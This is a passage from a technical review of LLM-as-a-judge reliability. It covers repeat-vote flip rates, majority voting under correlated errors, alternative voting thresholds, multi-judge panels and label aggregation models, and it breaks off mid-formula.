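Identical repeats send the same prompt each time, so any differences come from sampling or from the server. They test whether a rerun would give the same labels. Varied repeats change something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the instructions or the order of a list of required points, to test whether the labels depend on an arbitrary choice by the researcher. A judge can be consistent on identical repeats but not on varied ones. For example, a judge that always picks the first of two answers will choose the same answer on every identical repeat, but will choose the other one when their order is swapped.

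Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Gestura*, tested GPT-4o as a judge of whether a system had understood hand gestures. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as correct. They ran the judge three times with paraphrased instructions and reported a standard deviation of 0.09 in the verdicts. They consider this low but don't explain how they calculated it. If they averaged the standard deviation of the three verdicts on each item, roughly one item in six would have received a split vote, which is more disagreement than 0.09 might suggest.

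If each wording is run only once, a split vote could come from the change in wording or from the judge varying between identical runs. Separating the two causes requires several identical runs of each wording. If the votes over five runs are 5–0 with one wording and 1–4 with another, the wording is probably responsible.

### Fifty votes on close comparisons

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) collected far more votes per item than most studies. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two answers to each of 29 tasks in areas such as writing, coding, math and factual knowledge. One answer came from GPT-4o-mini and the other from GPT-4o. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, and when the judges scored the answers separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Each judge compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1, with the answers in random order, and returned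 "A", "B" or "tie".

The mean flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, or 13.6% overall. Few tasks were close to that mean:

| Flip rate | Tasks, GPT-4o-mini | Tasks, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 14 |
| 2% to 20% | 10 | 7 |
| 22% to 38% | 4 | 4 |
| 40% or more | 4 | 4 |

These counts come from the task-by-task results and differ from the paper's summary, which reports only 8 and 10 tasks with no flips. For each judge, the four least stable tasks account for nearly half of its flips. One task had a 56% flip rate, since its most common verdict, "tie", received 44% of the votes. A rate that high is possible only because the judge had three options.

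The three knowledge tasks had flip rates of 0% to 4%, but votes weren't always stable on tasks with a clear subject. On one math task, GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 46%, while GPT-4.1-mini never changed its verdict. Perhaps both answers were right, and the judges had to choose on style.

Some of the flips may also come from the changing order of the answers. GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A on 21 of the 29 tasks, which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the answer shown first. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the A answers, and Yagubyan accepts that a preference for its own answers could be part of the reason.

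Yagubyan then repeated the comparisons ten times at temperature 0. The mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven tasks, with a flip rate of 50% on one of them. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the server effects described above. If the order of the answers still varied, position bias could also have caused some of them. Using ten trials instead of fifty may also explain a small part of the fall.

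The rewording test used ten tasks, with 20 trials per prompt for each judge. Changing the prompt changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The paper calls the two prompts equivalent, but only the second asked the judge to think step by step. The test also didn't repeat the 20 trials with the first prompt to check for chance variation, which can change the most common verdict when votes are evenly split. The result is a good reason to test a second wording, but the 25% change may not be due to wording alone.

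Finally, Yagubyan drew random subsets of the votes to see how many were needed to match the verdict of all 50 trials. One vote matched it 86.6% of the time, three votes about 90%, and eleven votes 95%. Eleven is an average over very different tasks. Three votes were enough to reach 95% for the 14 tasks with a mean flip rate below 10%, while even 50 votes were not enough for the other 15.

This study is often relevant to binary labelling but did not test it. The votes were preferences between two close answers, not yes-or-no labels for correctness or coverage. They were measured against the judge's own long-run verdict, which no person checked for correctness. Yagubyan estimates that a single run over 100 questions produces 13.6 "incorrect" outcomes, but these are only departures from what the judge usually says. Eleven votes can recover a judge's usual mistake as well as its usual correct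 answer. The number also does not carry over to temperature 0, where the votes varied much less.

### Five runs at temperature zero

Biskupski and Kleber found much steadier votes in a study from March 2026. They ran twelve judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, five times at temperature 0 on 534 items, using three prompts and binary verdicts. Most items concerned unwanted content, such as personal information or instructions for crimes. For another 118, which were closer to correctness labels, the judges decided whether two short statements meant the same thing or whether an answer was factually correct according to a reference.

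The lowest agreement between runs for any combination of judge and prompt was 95.54%. Stability was almost the same across the three prompts. GPT-4o was slightly less consistent than some smaller models, such as Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

Agreement can be roughly compared with flip rate, though the two are different measures. With five binary votes per item, 95.54% agreement corresponds to a mean flip rate of at most 3%, whether the percentage counts matching pairs of votes or items with five identical votes. That upper limit is close to the 2.8% that Yagubyan measured for GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0.

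*HopWeaver* shows that GPT-4o can be less stable at the same temperature. Shen and colleagues had gpt-4o-2024-11-20 rate 100 questions that require information from two documents, again in five runs. One criterion was yes or no, but most, such as clarity and logical sophistication, had five levels from "very poor" to "very good".

The five ratings of an item had an average standard deviation of 0.348. Four identical ratings and one that is a single level away have a standard deviation of 0.4, so small shifts between neighbouring levels must have been common. Of the nine models tested, GPT-4o had the highest Krippendorff's alpha (0.740) but only the fifth-highest Fleiss' kappa (0.454). Both statistics adjust agreement for chance. The two rankings probably differ because kappa counts "good" against "very good" as a complete disagreement, while alpha can count it as a small one.

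| Test | Judge | Label | Temperature | Votes per item | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini | Better of two close answers, or tie | 1 | 50 | Mean flip rate 13.3% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini | Same | 0 | 10 | Mean flip rate 2.8% |
| Biskupski and Kleber | Twelve models, including GPT-4o | Yes or no | 0 | 5 | At least 95.5% agreement |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-4o | Mostly five levels | 0 | 5 | Average standard deviation 0.348 |

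Temperature explains most of the difference between the first two rows, because the judge and the tasks were the same. The items also matter. Yagubyan chose answers that were hard to tell apart, while Biskupski and Kleber used items that a human annotator had sorted into two categories and kept only judges that did well on them. Those judges probably had a yes-probability near one half on few items.

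The number of possible labels is a third reason. A yes/no label has one boundary, while a five-level scale has four, so more items will be close to a boundary. Turning the ratings into two categories would hide changes within a category, such as from "good" to "very good", but not changes that cross the cut-off.

When GPT-4o labels short answers against a reference at temperature 0, it is reasonable to expect a mean flip rate of a few percent, though the rate could be much higher for vague answers or partly covered points. Biskupski and Kleber warn that identical repeats at temperature 0 may not reflect the variation in real use, and recommend also testing reworded inputs with the same meaning. A researcher should therefore measure the flip rate on the items being scored instead of quoting one from another study.

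### Which versions of GPT-4o are still available

As of early December 2026, researchers can still call gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20, but OpenAI will shut both down on January 14, 2027. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Deprecations* list gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the original version, gpt-4o-2024-05-13. OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest in February.

OpenAI separately removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app on February 13, 2026. It said at the time that nothing would change in the API, the interface through which scripts call the model (OpenAI, 2026).

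OpenAI announced the January shutdown on October 14, three months ahead, although it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. The short notice drew objections in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after the shutdown, but most researchers will probably lose access. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini will shut down on the same day, so researchers will no longer be able to repeat Yagubyan's study exactly through the standard API.

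After a judge is retired, other researchers can still recalculate its agreement from saved votes, or compare those votes with new human labels. They can't add runs, try another wording, or have the same judge label a new model's answers. A score from a new judge in 2027 is hard to compare with a GPT-4o score from 2025, because both the answers and the judge have changed. The new judge can label the old answers too, which solves this problem, but only if someone saved them. In October 2026, a user of the same forum was looking for archived outputs from a retired version of GPT-3.5.

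Before January 14, researchers who still depend on GPT-4o should run it and OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, on the same items with the same prompt, and report how many labels change. Running each judge a few times is better than running it once, because some labels would change even if GPT-4o labelled the items again.

Anyone with a copy of a freely downloadable model can keep using it after its developer retires it. Researchers can also control the batch size and the software. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes systems that produce identical outputs across runs, even when the batches change. With such a system, repeating the same prompt at temperature 0 adds no information, and only sampling at a higher temperature or varying the prompt can show which items are doubtful.

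## Taking the majority vote: which errors it removes and which it keeps

Once each item has several votes, researchers usually keep the majority label. Across a whole set of items, this leaves more errors than a quick calculation predicts, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. The calculation, which is right for a single item, ignores this tendency and so predicts that voting will remove nearly all of the judge's errors.

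### From one vote to a majority

For an item with a known correct label, let p be the chance that a single vote gives that label. This equals the item's yes-probability if the correct label is yes, and one minus the yes-probability if it is no.

Suppose the judge votes three times, and each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others. All three votes are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three votes can be the wrong one. The majority is therefore right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). With p = 0.7, that is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

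The same counting works for any odd number of votes K:

chance of a correct majority = Σ C(K, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (K + 1)/2 to K

Here j is the number of right votes, and C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the K votes are right. With p = 0.7, five votes raise the chance of a correct label to 83.7%. With p = 0.2, three votes reduce it to 10.4%, and five reduce it to 5.8%. With p = 0.5, it stays at 50%.

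Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, shows that two more votes can change the majority only if it leads by a single vote and both new votes go against it. Going from one vote to three therefore changes the chance of a correct label by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the chance that a single vote is correct. This change is positive if p is above one half and negative if it is below, with a gain of 8.4 percentage points at p = 0.7 and a loss of 9.6 points at p = 0.2. Each further pair of votes changes the chance in the same direction, but by less.

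### Condorcet's theorem and shared evidence

The Marquis de Condorcet applied this reasoning to group decisions in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that all voters have the same chance, above one half, of being right and that their votes are independent. Independence means that learning whether one voter is right doesn't help to predict whether another is. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd number of voters becomes more accurate as that number grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

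Repeated calls to a judge may not be independent, even though no call can see another's verdict. Votes can be correlated without influencing one another if they have a common cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, give the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind blows to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same misleading evidence, so adding jurors doesn't help. Someone who knew the truth and saw the first ten jurors get it wrong would expect the eleventh to get it wrong too. In their model, as the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

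A judge that votes repeatedly is a more extreme case, because its votes share the model as well as the question, the reference and the answer. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026), repeated samples from a fixed model are independent for a given item, as long as the prompt, model version and serving conditions stay the same. The majority formula is then exact for that item, but it fails across a set of items because p, the probability that a single vote is correct, varies between them. A wrong first vote suggests that the item may have a low p, so the second vote is more likely to be wrong as well.

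### One hundred items with three levels of difficulty

Suppose a judge labels 100 items. On 80 of them, each vote is right with probability 0.95. On another 10 the probability is 0.7, and on the last 10 it is 0.2. The table shows how many labels will be right on average:

| Items | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes | Endless votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 with p = 0.95 | 76.0 | 79.4 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 80 |
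| 10 with p = 0.7 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 10 with p = 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All 100 | 85.0 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 90 |
| Prediction if every vote were independent with p = 0.85 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 97.3 | 99.7 | 100 |

Five votes raise the accuracy from 85% to about 88.9%, and no number of votes can raise it above 90%. Calculating from the 85% alone, as if all votes were independent, would give 97.3% for five votes and wrongly suggest that further votes would remove the remaining errors.

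Voting moves each item's result towards the label the judge gives most often. This corrects occasional errors on the first 90 items, but on the last 10 it overrides the occasional correct vote. As votes are added, expected accuracy approaches the share of items on which the judge is right more often than not, plus half of any items on which it is right exactly half the time. Eleven votes, which usually recovered the judge's long-run verdict in Yagubyan's study, would bring this judge close to that limit but not past it.

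The votes don't show which items majority voting makes less accurate. Sasahara and colleagues point out that vote splits have the same distribution whether the judge labels an item correctly with probability p or 1 − p. With five votes, an item with p = 0.8 splits four to one about 42% of the time, and so does an item with p = 0.2. You need the correct label to tell whether the majority is right.

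### Error correlation and the beta-binomial correction

A single number, the error correlation, describes how strongly votes on the same item tend to be right or wrong together. It is 0 if p is the same for every item and 1 if the judge is either always right or always wrong on each item. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, calculates it from two votes per item:

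ρ = (ν − m²) / (m(1 − m))

In this formula, m is the average accuracy of a single vote, and ν is the share of items on which both votes are right. In the 100-item example, m is 0.85 and ν is 0.775, so ρ is 0.0525 / 0.1275, or about 0.41.

The correlation ρ determines how much new information extra votes provide. *SLMJury* (2026) uses a standard formula in which the variance of the average error over K votes is proportional to (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K. With a correlation of 0.41, five votes reduce the variance about as much as 1.9 independent votes would. With a correlation of 0.95, they reduce it only as much as 1.04 independent votes would.

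To predict the accuracy of a majority, a researcher also needs to know how p is spread over the items. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, assume that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, fix the shape of the curve:

α = m × s and β = (1 − m) × s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

Averaging the majority formula over this curve gives the beta-binomial prediction:

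Σ C(K, j) × B(α + j, β + K − j) / B(α, β), again summed over j from (K + 1)/2 to K

B is the beta function, which most statistics software includes. For the 100 items, α is 1.21 and β is 0.21. With five votes, the formula predicts 87.9%, one point below the true value of 88.9%, because three separate groups of items don't follow a beta distribution. The prediction that assumed independence was more than eight points too high.

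Yang and colleagues tested the correction on judges that picked the better of two answers, using 419 examples from LLMBar, which is designed to mislead judges, and 894 from PandaLM, a broader set. They sampled each judge several times at temperature 0.7 and took the majority. Predictions that assumed independence had a median error of 0.078 on LLMBar and 0.093 on PandaLM, on a scale from 0 to 1. The beta-binomial correction reduced the median errors to 0.008 and 0.004, and no corrected prediction was off by more than 0.02.

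The error correlations on LLMBar were high, ranging from 0.944 to 0.972 for judges from the freely downloadable Qwen3 family and from 0.664 to 0.706 for judges from the company MiniMax. At a correlation of 0.95, the votes are nearly always wrong on the same items, so a majority vote corrects almost no errors. The smallest Qwen3 judge had an accuracy of 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five.

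That small rise is odd, since a judge that is right less than half the time should not normally gain from voting. If the votes were independent, accuracy would fall to 0.431 with five votes, and the beta-binomial formula predicts almost no change. The rise from one vote to five is about eight examples, so it may be chance. Temperature may also have contributed, because the paper reports the 0.463 accuracy for a single run of the same judge at temperature 0.1.

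These correlations come from preferences between two answers, and none of the judges was GPT-4o, so they are not good estimates for GPT-4o's correctness or coverage labels. The same method can be used for those labels, and it needs only items with human labels and two or more votes on each.

### When accuracy rises and then falls

Because voting improves some items and worsens others, overall accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. In an example based on one of Liu's distributions, 60 of 100 items have p = 0.8 and the other 40 have p = 0.3. Accuracy is 60% with one vote, 62.4% with three, and 63.0% with five. It then falls with more votes, approaching 60% as the number of votes grows without limit. The items at 0.8 are further from one half, so they get most of their improvement from the first few votes. The items at 0.3 approach a consistently wrong majority more slowly, so they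 keep losing accuracy after the others have mostly stopped gaining.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reports a similar result for six judges that gave yes-or-no labels for whether an output met a written criterion. The researchers collected nine votes per criterion at temperature 1 and compared the majority with a single vote, using balanced accuracy averaged over categories of criteria. For research reports, where the criteria resemble required points, taking the majority of three votes changed the score by between −0.2 and +0.9 points, and taking the majority of nine added between 0.3 and 0.9. The effects were larger for records of coding agents at work, where three votes added between 0.4 and 3.3 points, but nine votes changed the score by between −3.6 and +4.0.

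The loss was for GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model from OpenAI. Its score rose by 0.6 points with three votes, then fell to 0.1 points below the single-vote score with five, 1.3 below with seven and 3.6 below with nine. On the one-fifth of criteria that it usually got wrong, single votes were right 10.5% of the time, majorities of five 4.4% and majorities of nine never. The last result follows by definition, because the researchers used the same nine votes to identify those criteria. The coding test also had only about 170 criteria, so a few labels could have moved the score noticeably. But the other five judges all gained from voting on the coding criteria, and most of the gain came within the first three to five votes, the range the paper recommends as a starting point.

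### GPT-4o on 18,000 algebra solutions

In 2025, education researchers tested how majority voting affects GPT-4o's correctness labels on college algebra. They used 18,000 worked solutions to 20 questions, written by six language models and marked by hand. They gave GPT-4o each solution with the correct answer and asked it to reply "True" or "False". They first asked once per solution, then asked ten times and took the most common label, using the default temperature throughout.

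A single GPT-4o vote matched the human label for 90.64% of the solutions, and the majority of ten votes matched it for 91.93%. Voting corrected a net total of about 232 labels and required 162,000 extra calls, or roughly 700 per corrected label. Changing the judge would have been more effective. A single vote from GPT-4.1-mini matched the human label 94.42% of the time, and one from the smaller GPT-4.1-nano matched it 92.26% of the time, both higher than GPT-4o with ten votes. Voting raised GPT-4.1-mini's agreement only slightly, to 94.47%.

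The results by question show where GPT-4o's remaining errors were:

| Question | Correct according to humans | Marked correct, 1 vote | Marked correct, 10 votes | Agreement with humans, 1 vote | Agreement with humans, 10 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.4% | 39.4% | 43.6% | 80.4% | 84.6% |
| 6 | 16.8% | 44.3% | 45.1% | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 44.8% | 43.0% | 37.8% | 82.9% | 82.1% |
| All 20 | 44.0% | 47.9% | 47.8% | 90.6% | 91.9% |

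Voting helped most on question 20, which suggests that many of GPT-4o's errors there were occasional. On question 6, GPT-4o accepted far too many solutions, and it accepted just as many with ten votes as with one. These errors were probably consistent, like those on the last ten items in the earlier example.

Question 5 was the only one on which voting reduced agreement with the human labels. Going from one vote to ten lowered the share of solutions that GPT-4o wrongly accepted from 7.7% to 5.4%, but raised the share it wrongly rejected from 9.4% to 12.4%. The total number of errors rose only slightly, but the two kinds no longer almost cancelled out, so the share marked correct fell from about 2 points below the human figure to 7 points below.

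Over all 20 questions, voting made the individual labels more accurate but not the score, which is the share of solutions marked correct. Wrong acceptances fell from 6.6% to 6.0% of the solutions, and wrong rejections from 2.7% to 2.1%. Because both fell by about the same amount, the score stayed almost 4 percentage points too high.

### Checking with two votes whether more would help

The algebra researchers could measure the gain because they had human labels for every item. With a smaller labelled sample, two votes per item are enough for a first estimate. Liu proves that a majority of three will be more accurate than a single vote if items with exactly one right vote are more than twice as common as items with two wrong votes. The share of items with one right vote shows how often the judge's two votes disagree, and the share with two wrong votes shows how often it repeats a mistake.

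The 100-item example falls exactly on this threshold. On average, 15 items will have one right vote and 7.5 will have none, so these counts can't guarantee a gain. A judge that is always right on 70 items and guesses at random on the other 30 would produce the same counts, and voting would never help it. So would a judge that is right 91% of the time on about 93 items and always wrong on the other 7, but three votes would raise its accuracy from 85% to 91.2%. By Liu's formulas, 85% and 91.2% are the lowest and highest three-vote accuracies possible with these counts, and the example judge's 88.3% lies between them.

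Two votes are a much weaker basis for predicting the effect of many. With the same counts, accuracy after unlimited votes could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. It would be 70% if the judge were right slightly less than half the time on each of the 30 uncertain items, because voting would eventually get all of them wrong.

These figures treat the counts as exact, but counts from a small sample could easily be off, so Liu also calculates margins of error. Liu tried the method on two public sets of yes-or-no questions. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, which is close to a coverage label, and QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing. In some settings, two votes were enough to show that voting would add more than half a percentage point of accuracy. In one case, a model that was less accurate than another with single votes became the more accurate of the two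 after voting, so the best judge for one run may not be the best for five.

### Ties and odd numbers of votes

An even number of votes can tie. With ten votes, a doubtful item with p = 0.7 splits five to five about 10% of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, four votes are exactly as accurate as three, and ten are as accurate as nine.

If an unreadable reply leaves the vote tied, the researcher can keep whichever label came first. Liu notes that this is as fair as a coin toss, and anyone with the saved votes can reproduce the result.

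Counting every tie as "no" makes the judge stricter. Suppose the judge votes twice on each item, and each vote is independently right with probability 0.7. If a yes label requires two yes votes, the judge will accept only 49% of the good answers, compared with 70% after one vote, and correctly reject 91% of the bad ones, compared with 70%. This can be useful for filtering training data, where a bad example may do more harm than a missing good one, but it would distort a benchmark score.

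### What voting costs and when one run is enough

Five votes cost about five times as much as one, but a researcher who only needs the majority label can often stop early, because once three of five planned votes agree, any remaining votes can't change the result. In the 100-item example, stopping then would reduce the average number of calls from 500 to about 328 without changing any majority label. But the votes would no longer be suitable for calculating a flip rate.

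Another way to save money is to repeat only the doubtful items. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) develops methods that make more calls for items where the judge's scores vary and few for items where they don't. This approach suits cases where each label matters, such as when a student receives it as a grade, but it can't detect a mistake that the judge makes every time.

If only the average score matters, money is usually better spent on more items than on repeated votes. Suppose a judge says yes to 60% of a model's answers with probability 0.95 and to the other 40% with probability 0.05. A researcher who can afford 1,000 calls would get a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points by judging 1,000 answers once, but 3.2 points by judging 200 answers five times each. Extra votes reduce only the error from variation between calls, while extra items also reduce the error from variation between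 answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance in scores on a multiple-choice benchmark. That test had no judge, but the paper also concluded that researchers should use more questions before repeating any. Repeats make more sense when the researcher has already used every available item.

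A single run at temperature 0 can also give much of the benefit of a vote. If the judge returns only a verdict, that run gives the same label as a majority vote over unlimited samples at temperature 1, apart from small server effects. In the 100-item example, it would therefore reach 90%, more than a majority vote over five samples. The match is less exact if the judge writes its reasoning first, because the run follows only one line of reasoning, and others might more often lead to a different verdict.

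The evidence for GPT-4o suggests that majority voting adds little to a single run that always takes the most likely token. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025), GPT-4o rated answers from 1 to 5. When it also gave written feedback, the ratings from a single run of this kind correlated with human ratings at 0.635, and the most common of five sampled ratings correlated at 0.647. When it gave only a score, the correlations were 0.636 and 0.643. The gain could be different for yes-or-no labels, since the study used a five-level scale.

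One careful run is therefore a reasonable choice for short answers with a clear reference, especially if a small test shows few flips. Money for extra votes may be better spent on finding out why the judge gets certain items wrong. If a clearer prompt raised p from 0.2 to 0.7 on the ten worst items in the example, a single sampled vote would be right 90% of the time, as often as the majority of an unlimited number of votes with the old prompt.

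## Other voting rules and panels of different judges

A majority vote treats the judge's two kinds of error alike, because it takes as many votes to accept a bad answer as to reject a good one. But one kind of error often does more harm than the other. In a review queue, for example, every false alarm wastes a reviewer's time. Researchers can allow for this by changing how many yes votes a yes label requires. They can also collect votes from several models, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes.

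### Five votes under different rules

Suppose again that a chatbot replies "about a week" when the reference is "seven days", and that the judge's yes-probability for this reply is 80%. With five votes, the chance of five yes votes is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%. The chance of exactly four is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 41.0%. A rule that requires a unanimous yes therefore accepts the reply about a third of the time. If it takes two no votes to veto a yes, the reply passes 73.7% of the time. The table shows how often each rule returns yes for this and other yes-probabilities:

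| Yes-probability | Unanimous yes (5 of 5) | Two no votes veto (4 of 5) | Majority (3 of 5) | Only a unanimous no rejects (1 of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.4% | 97.7% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 32.8% | 73.7% | 94.2% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 18.8% | 50.0% | 96.9% |
| 20% | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 5.8% | 67.2% |
| 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 22.6% |

A unanimity rule gets stricter with every extra run. The reply with a yes-probability of 80% has a 51% chance of three yes votes out of three, but only an 11% chance of ten out of ten. A result based on unanimous votes means little unless the paper gives the number of runs.

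Researchers can also keep the share of yes votes as a score. Averaged over all items, this share has the same expected value as the score from a single run, while the other rules can shift it. If 100 answers each had a yes-probability of 60%, the average share would be about 60%, but a majority of five would accept about 68 answers and a unanimous rule about 8. Keeping the share also lets researchers choose a threshold later. The share is imprecise for a single item. With five votes and a yes-probability of 80%, its standard deviation is 18 percentage points. A share of 80% also does not mean that the answer has an 80% chance of being correct.

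To choose a threshold, the researcher needs that chance and the costs of the two errors. Accepting an answer is the cheaper choice when its chance of being good is greater than

cost of accepting a bad answer / (cost of accepting a bad answer + cost of rejecting a good one)

If accepting a bad answer is four times as harmful as rejecting a good one, an answer should be accepted only when the chance that it is good is above 80%. Suppose that in a sample with human labels, 95% of the answers with five yes votes out of five are good, but only 70% of those with four. The rule should then require all five votes to be yes. If the two errors are equally harmful, four yes votes are enough.

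### MagicSchool's unanimous-fail rule

False alarms were a bigger problem than missed failures at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's 21 judges, each of which checks outputs for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis, excessive praise or a mathematical error. Analysts review the flagged outputs. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures that the judges had reported over six months and failed to confirm 94% of them.

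The company's new rule flags an output only if every run of the same judge returns "fail". The rule uses one to five runs, depending on the kind of failure. The software stops at the first "pass", so most outputs need only about one call. If an output fails some runs but not all, the system records it without adding it to the main queue.

The researchers compared the old and new setups on 2,482 synthetic test cases. The old judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were real failures, a precision of 0.6%. The new judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were real, a precision of 48.9%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers checked the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones fully by hand, and they had used the same test cases to choose the new setup.

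Voting explains only a small part of the improvement. The company also chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge for each kind of failure, and rewrote most of the rubrics. For example, three phrases of praise close together used to be enough for a "fail", but the new rubric requires at least five, and the praise must visibly displace educational content.

In an early test with three judges, Rohlfs and colleagues kept the rubrics fixed and went from one run to three, which reduced flags by about 40% on average. If voting had removed 40% of all 4,002 flags without losing a real failure, precision would have risen only to 1.0%. Five of the final judges use a single run, including the one for reading level, whose flags fell from 11.3% of the test cases to none. The number of real failures found also rose from 24 to 43, which requiring unanimity can't explain because it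 can only remove flags. Rohlfs and colleagues consider the rubric changes the main cause of the improvement, but they didn't test every combination.

To check that the judges still caught serious failures, the team wrote 570 synthetic examples and had people confirm that each one was unambiguous. The new setup flagged all of them, while the old setup had caught between 73.3% and 100%, depending on the kind of failure. The team also used this check to choose rubrics, and rejected one because it passed a reply that answered a student's academic question but ignored the student's message "I can't take this anymore".

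The test provides little evidence about less obvious failures. If a judge notices a failure in 90% of runs, five runs will all flag it only 59% of the time. Some kinds of failure also had few examples, and with only 12, a perfect result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. Rohlfs and colleagues accept the risk of missing failures because the queue only informs later product decisions. They advise against using the rule for live moderation, where a missed failure could reach a student.

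### When judges share a leaning towards yes

Judges in other projects are too lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, as judges of programming feedback. The same models had written the feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't there.

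Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). A judge that accepted everything would be right about 92.5% of the time.

A majority vote can't correct an error that most of the judges make. Suppose five judges each independently have a 25% chance of noticing that a piece of feedback is invalid. A majority will notice only 10% of the time, less often than one judge alone. If two objections are enough to reject the feedback, the panel will catch the error 37% of the time, and if one is enough, 76%. But requiring fewer objections also makes the panel reject more valid feedback. If each judge wrongly objects to 4% of valid feedback, the panel will reject 0.1% of it by majority, 1.5% if two objections are enough, and 18% if one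 is.

In the study itself, a majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges called it invalid raised this to 30.9%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The gain is modest because the judges tended to miss the same invalid feedback. Fourteen independent judges that each caught 25% would have caught about 48% under the same rule. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback was missed by all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught it.

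The veto estimated the share of valid feedback from each model much more accurately than the majority did. Its largest error over the six models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 14.8 for the majority. But much of that difference came from missing votes. About 9.7% of the judgments were missing or unreadable, and the majority rule needed eight "valid" votes, so a missing vote had the same effect as an objection. After the researchers filled most of the gaps, the majority's largest error fell to 4.8 points. The gaps hardly affected the veto because it counts only actual objections.

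The veto's estimates were accurate mainly because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. It still let through 69% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the best number of objections, and a different task or panel may need another number.

### Conditional independence and overcounted votes

A panel can also give some judges more weight than others. The classic method, which A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, needs no human labels. It starts with provisional labels, such as the majority's, and estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity as if those labels were correct. It then uses the estimates to recalculate how likely each label is, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

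To combine the votes on an item, the method starts from the odds that a typical item is positive. Each yes vote multiplies the odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and each no vote multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a yes vote multiplies the odds by 3 and a no vote divides them by 7. If the odds start even and three such judges vote yes, yes and no, the odds become 3 × 3 / 7, or a 56% chance that the item is positive.

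Multiplying in this way assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the correct label is known, one judge's vote gives no further information about another's. Suppose instead that the two judges that voted yes always return the same verdict. The second yes then adds nothing, so the odds are 3 / 7, and the chance that yes is correct is 30%. By counting the same opinion twice, the method has returned the less likely label. This can also happen when two judges aren't exact copies but tend to make the same mistakes.

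In a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop this assumption. An Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, gives each pair of judges a number for how strongly their votes go together. For a given correct label, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

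exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

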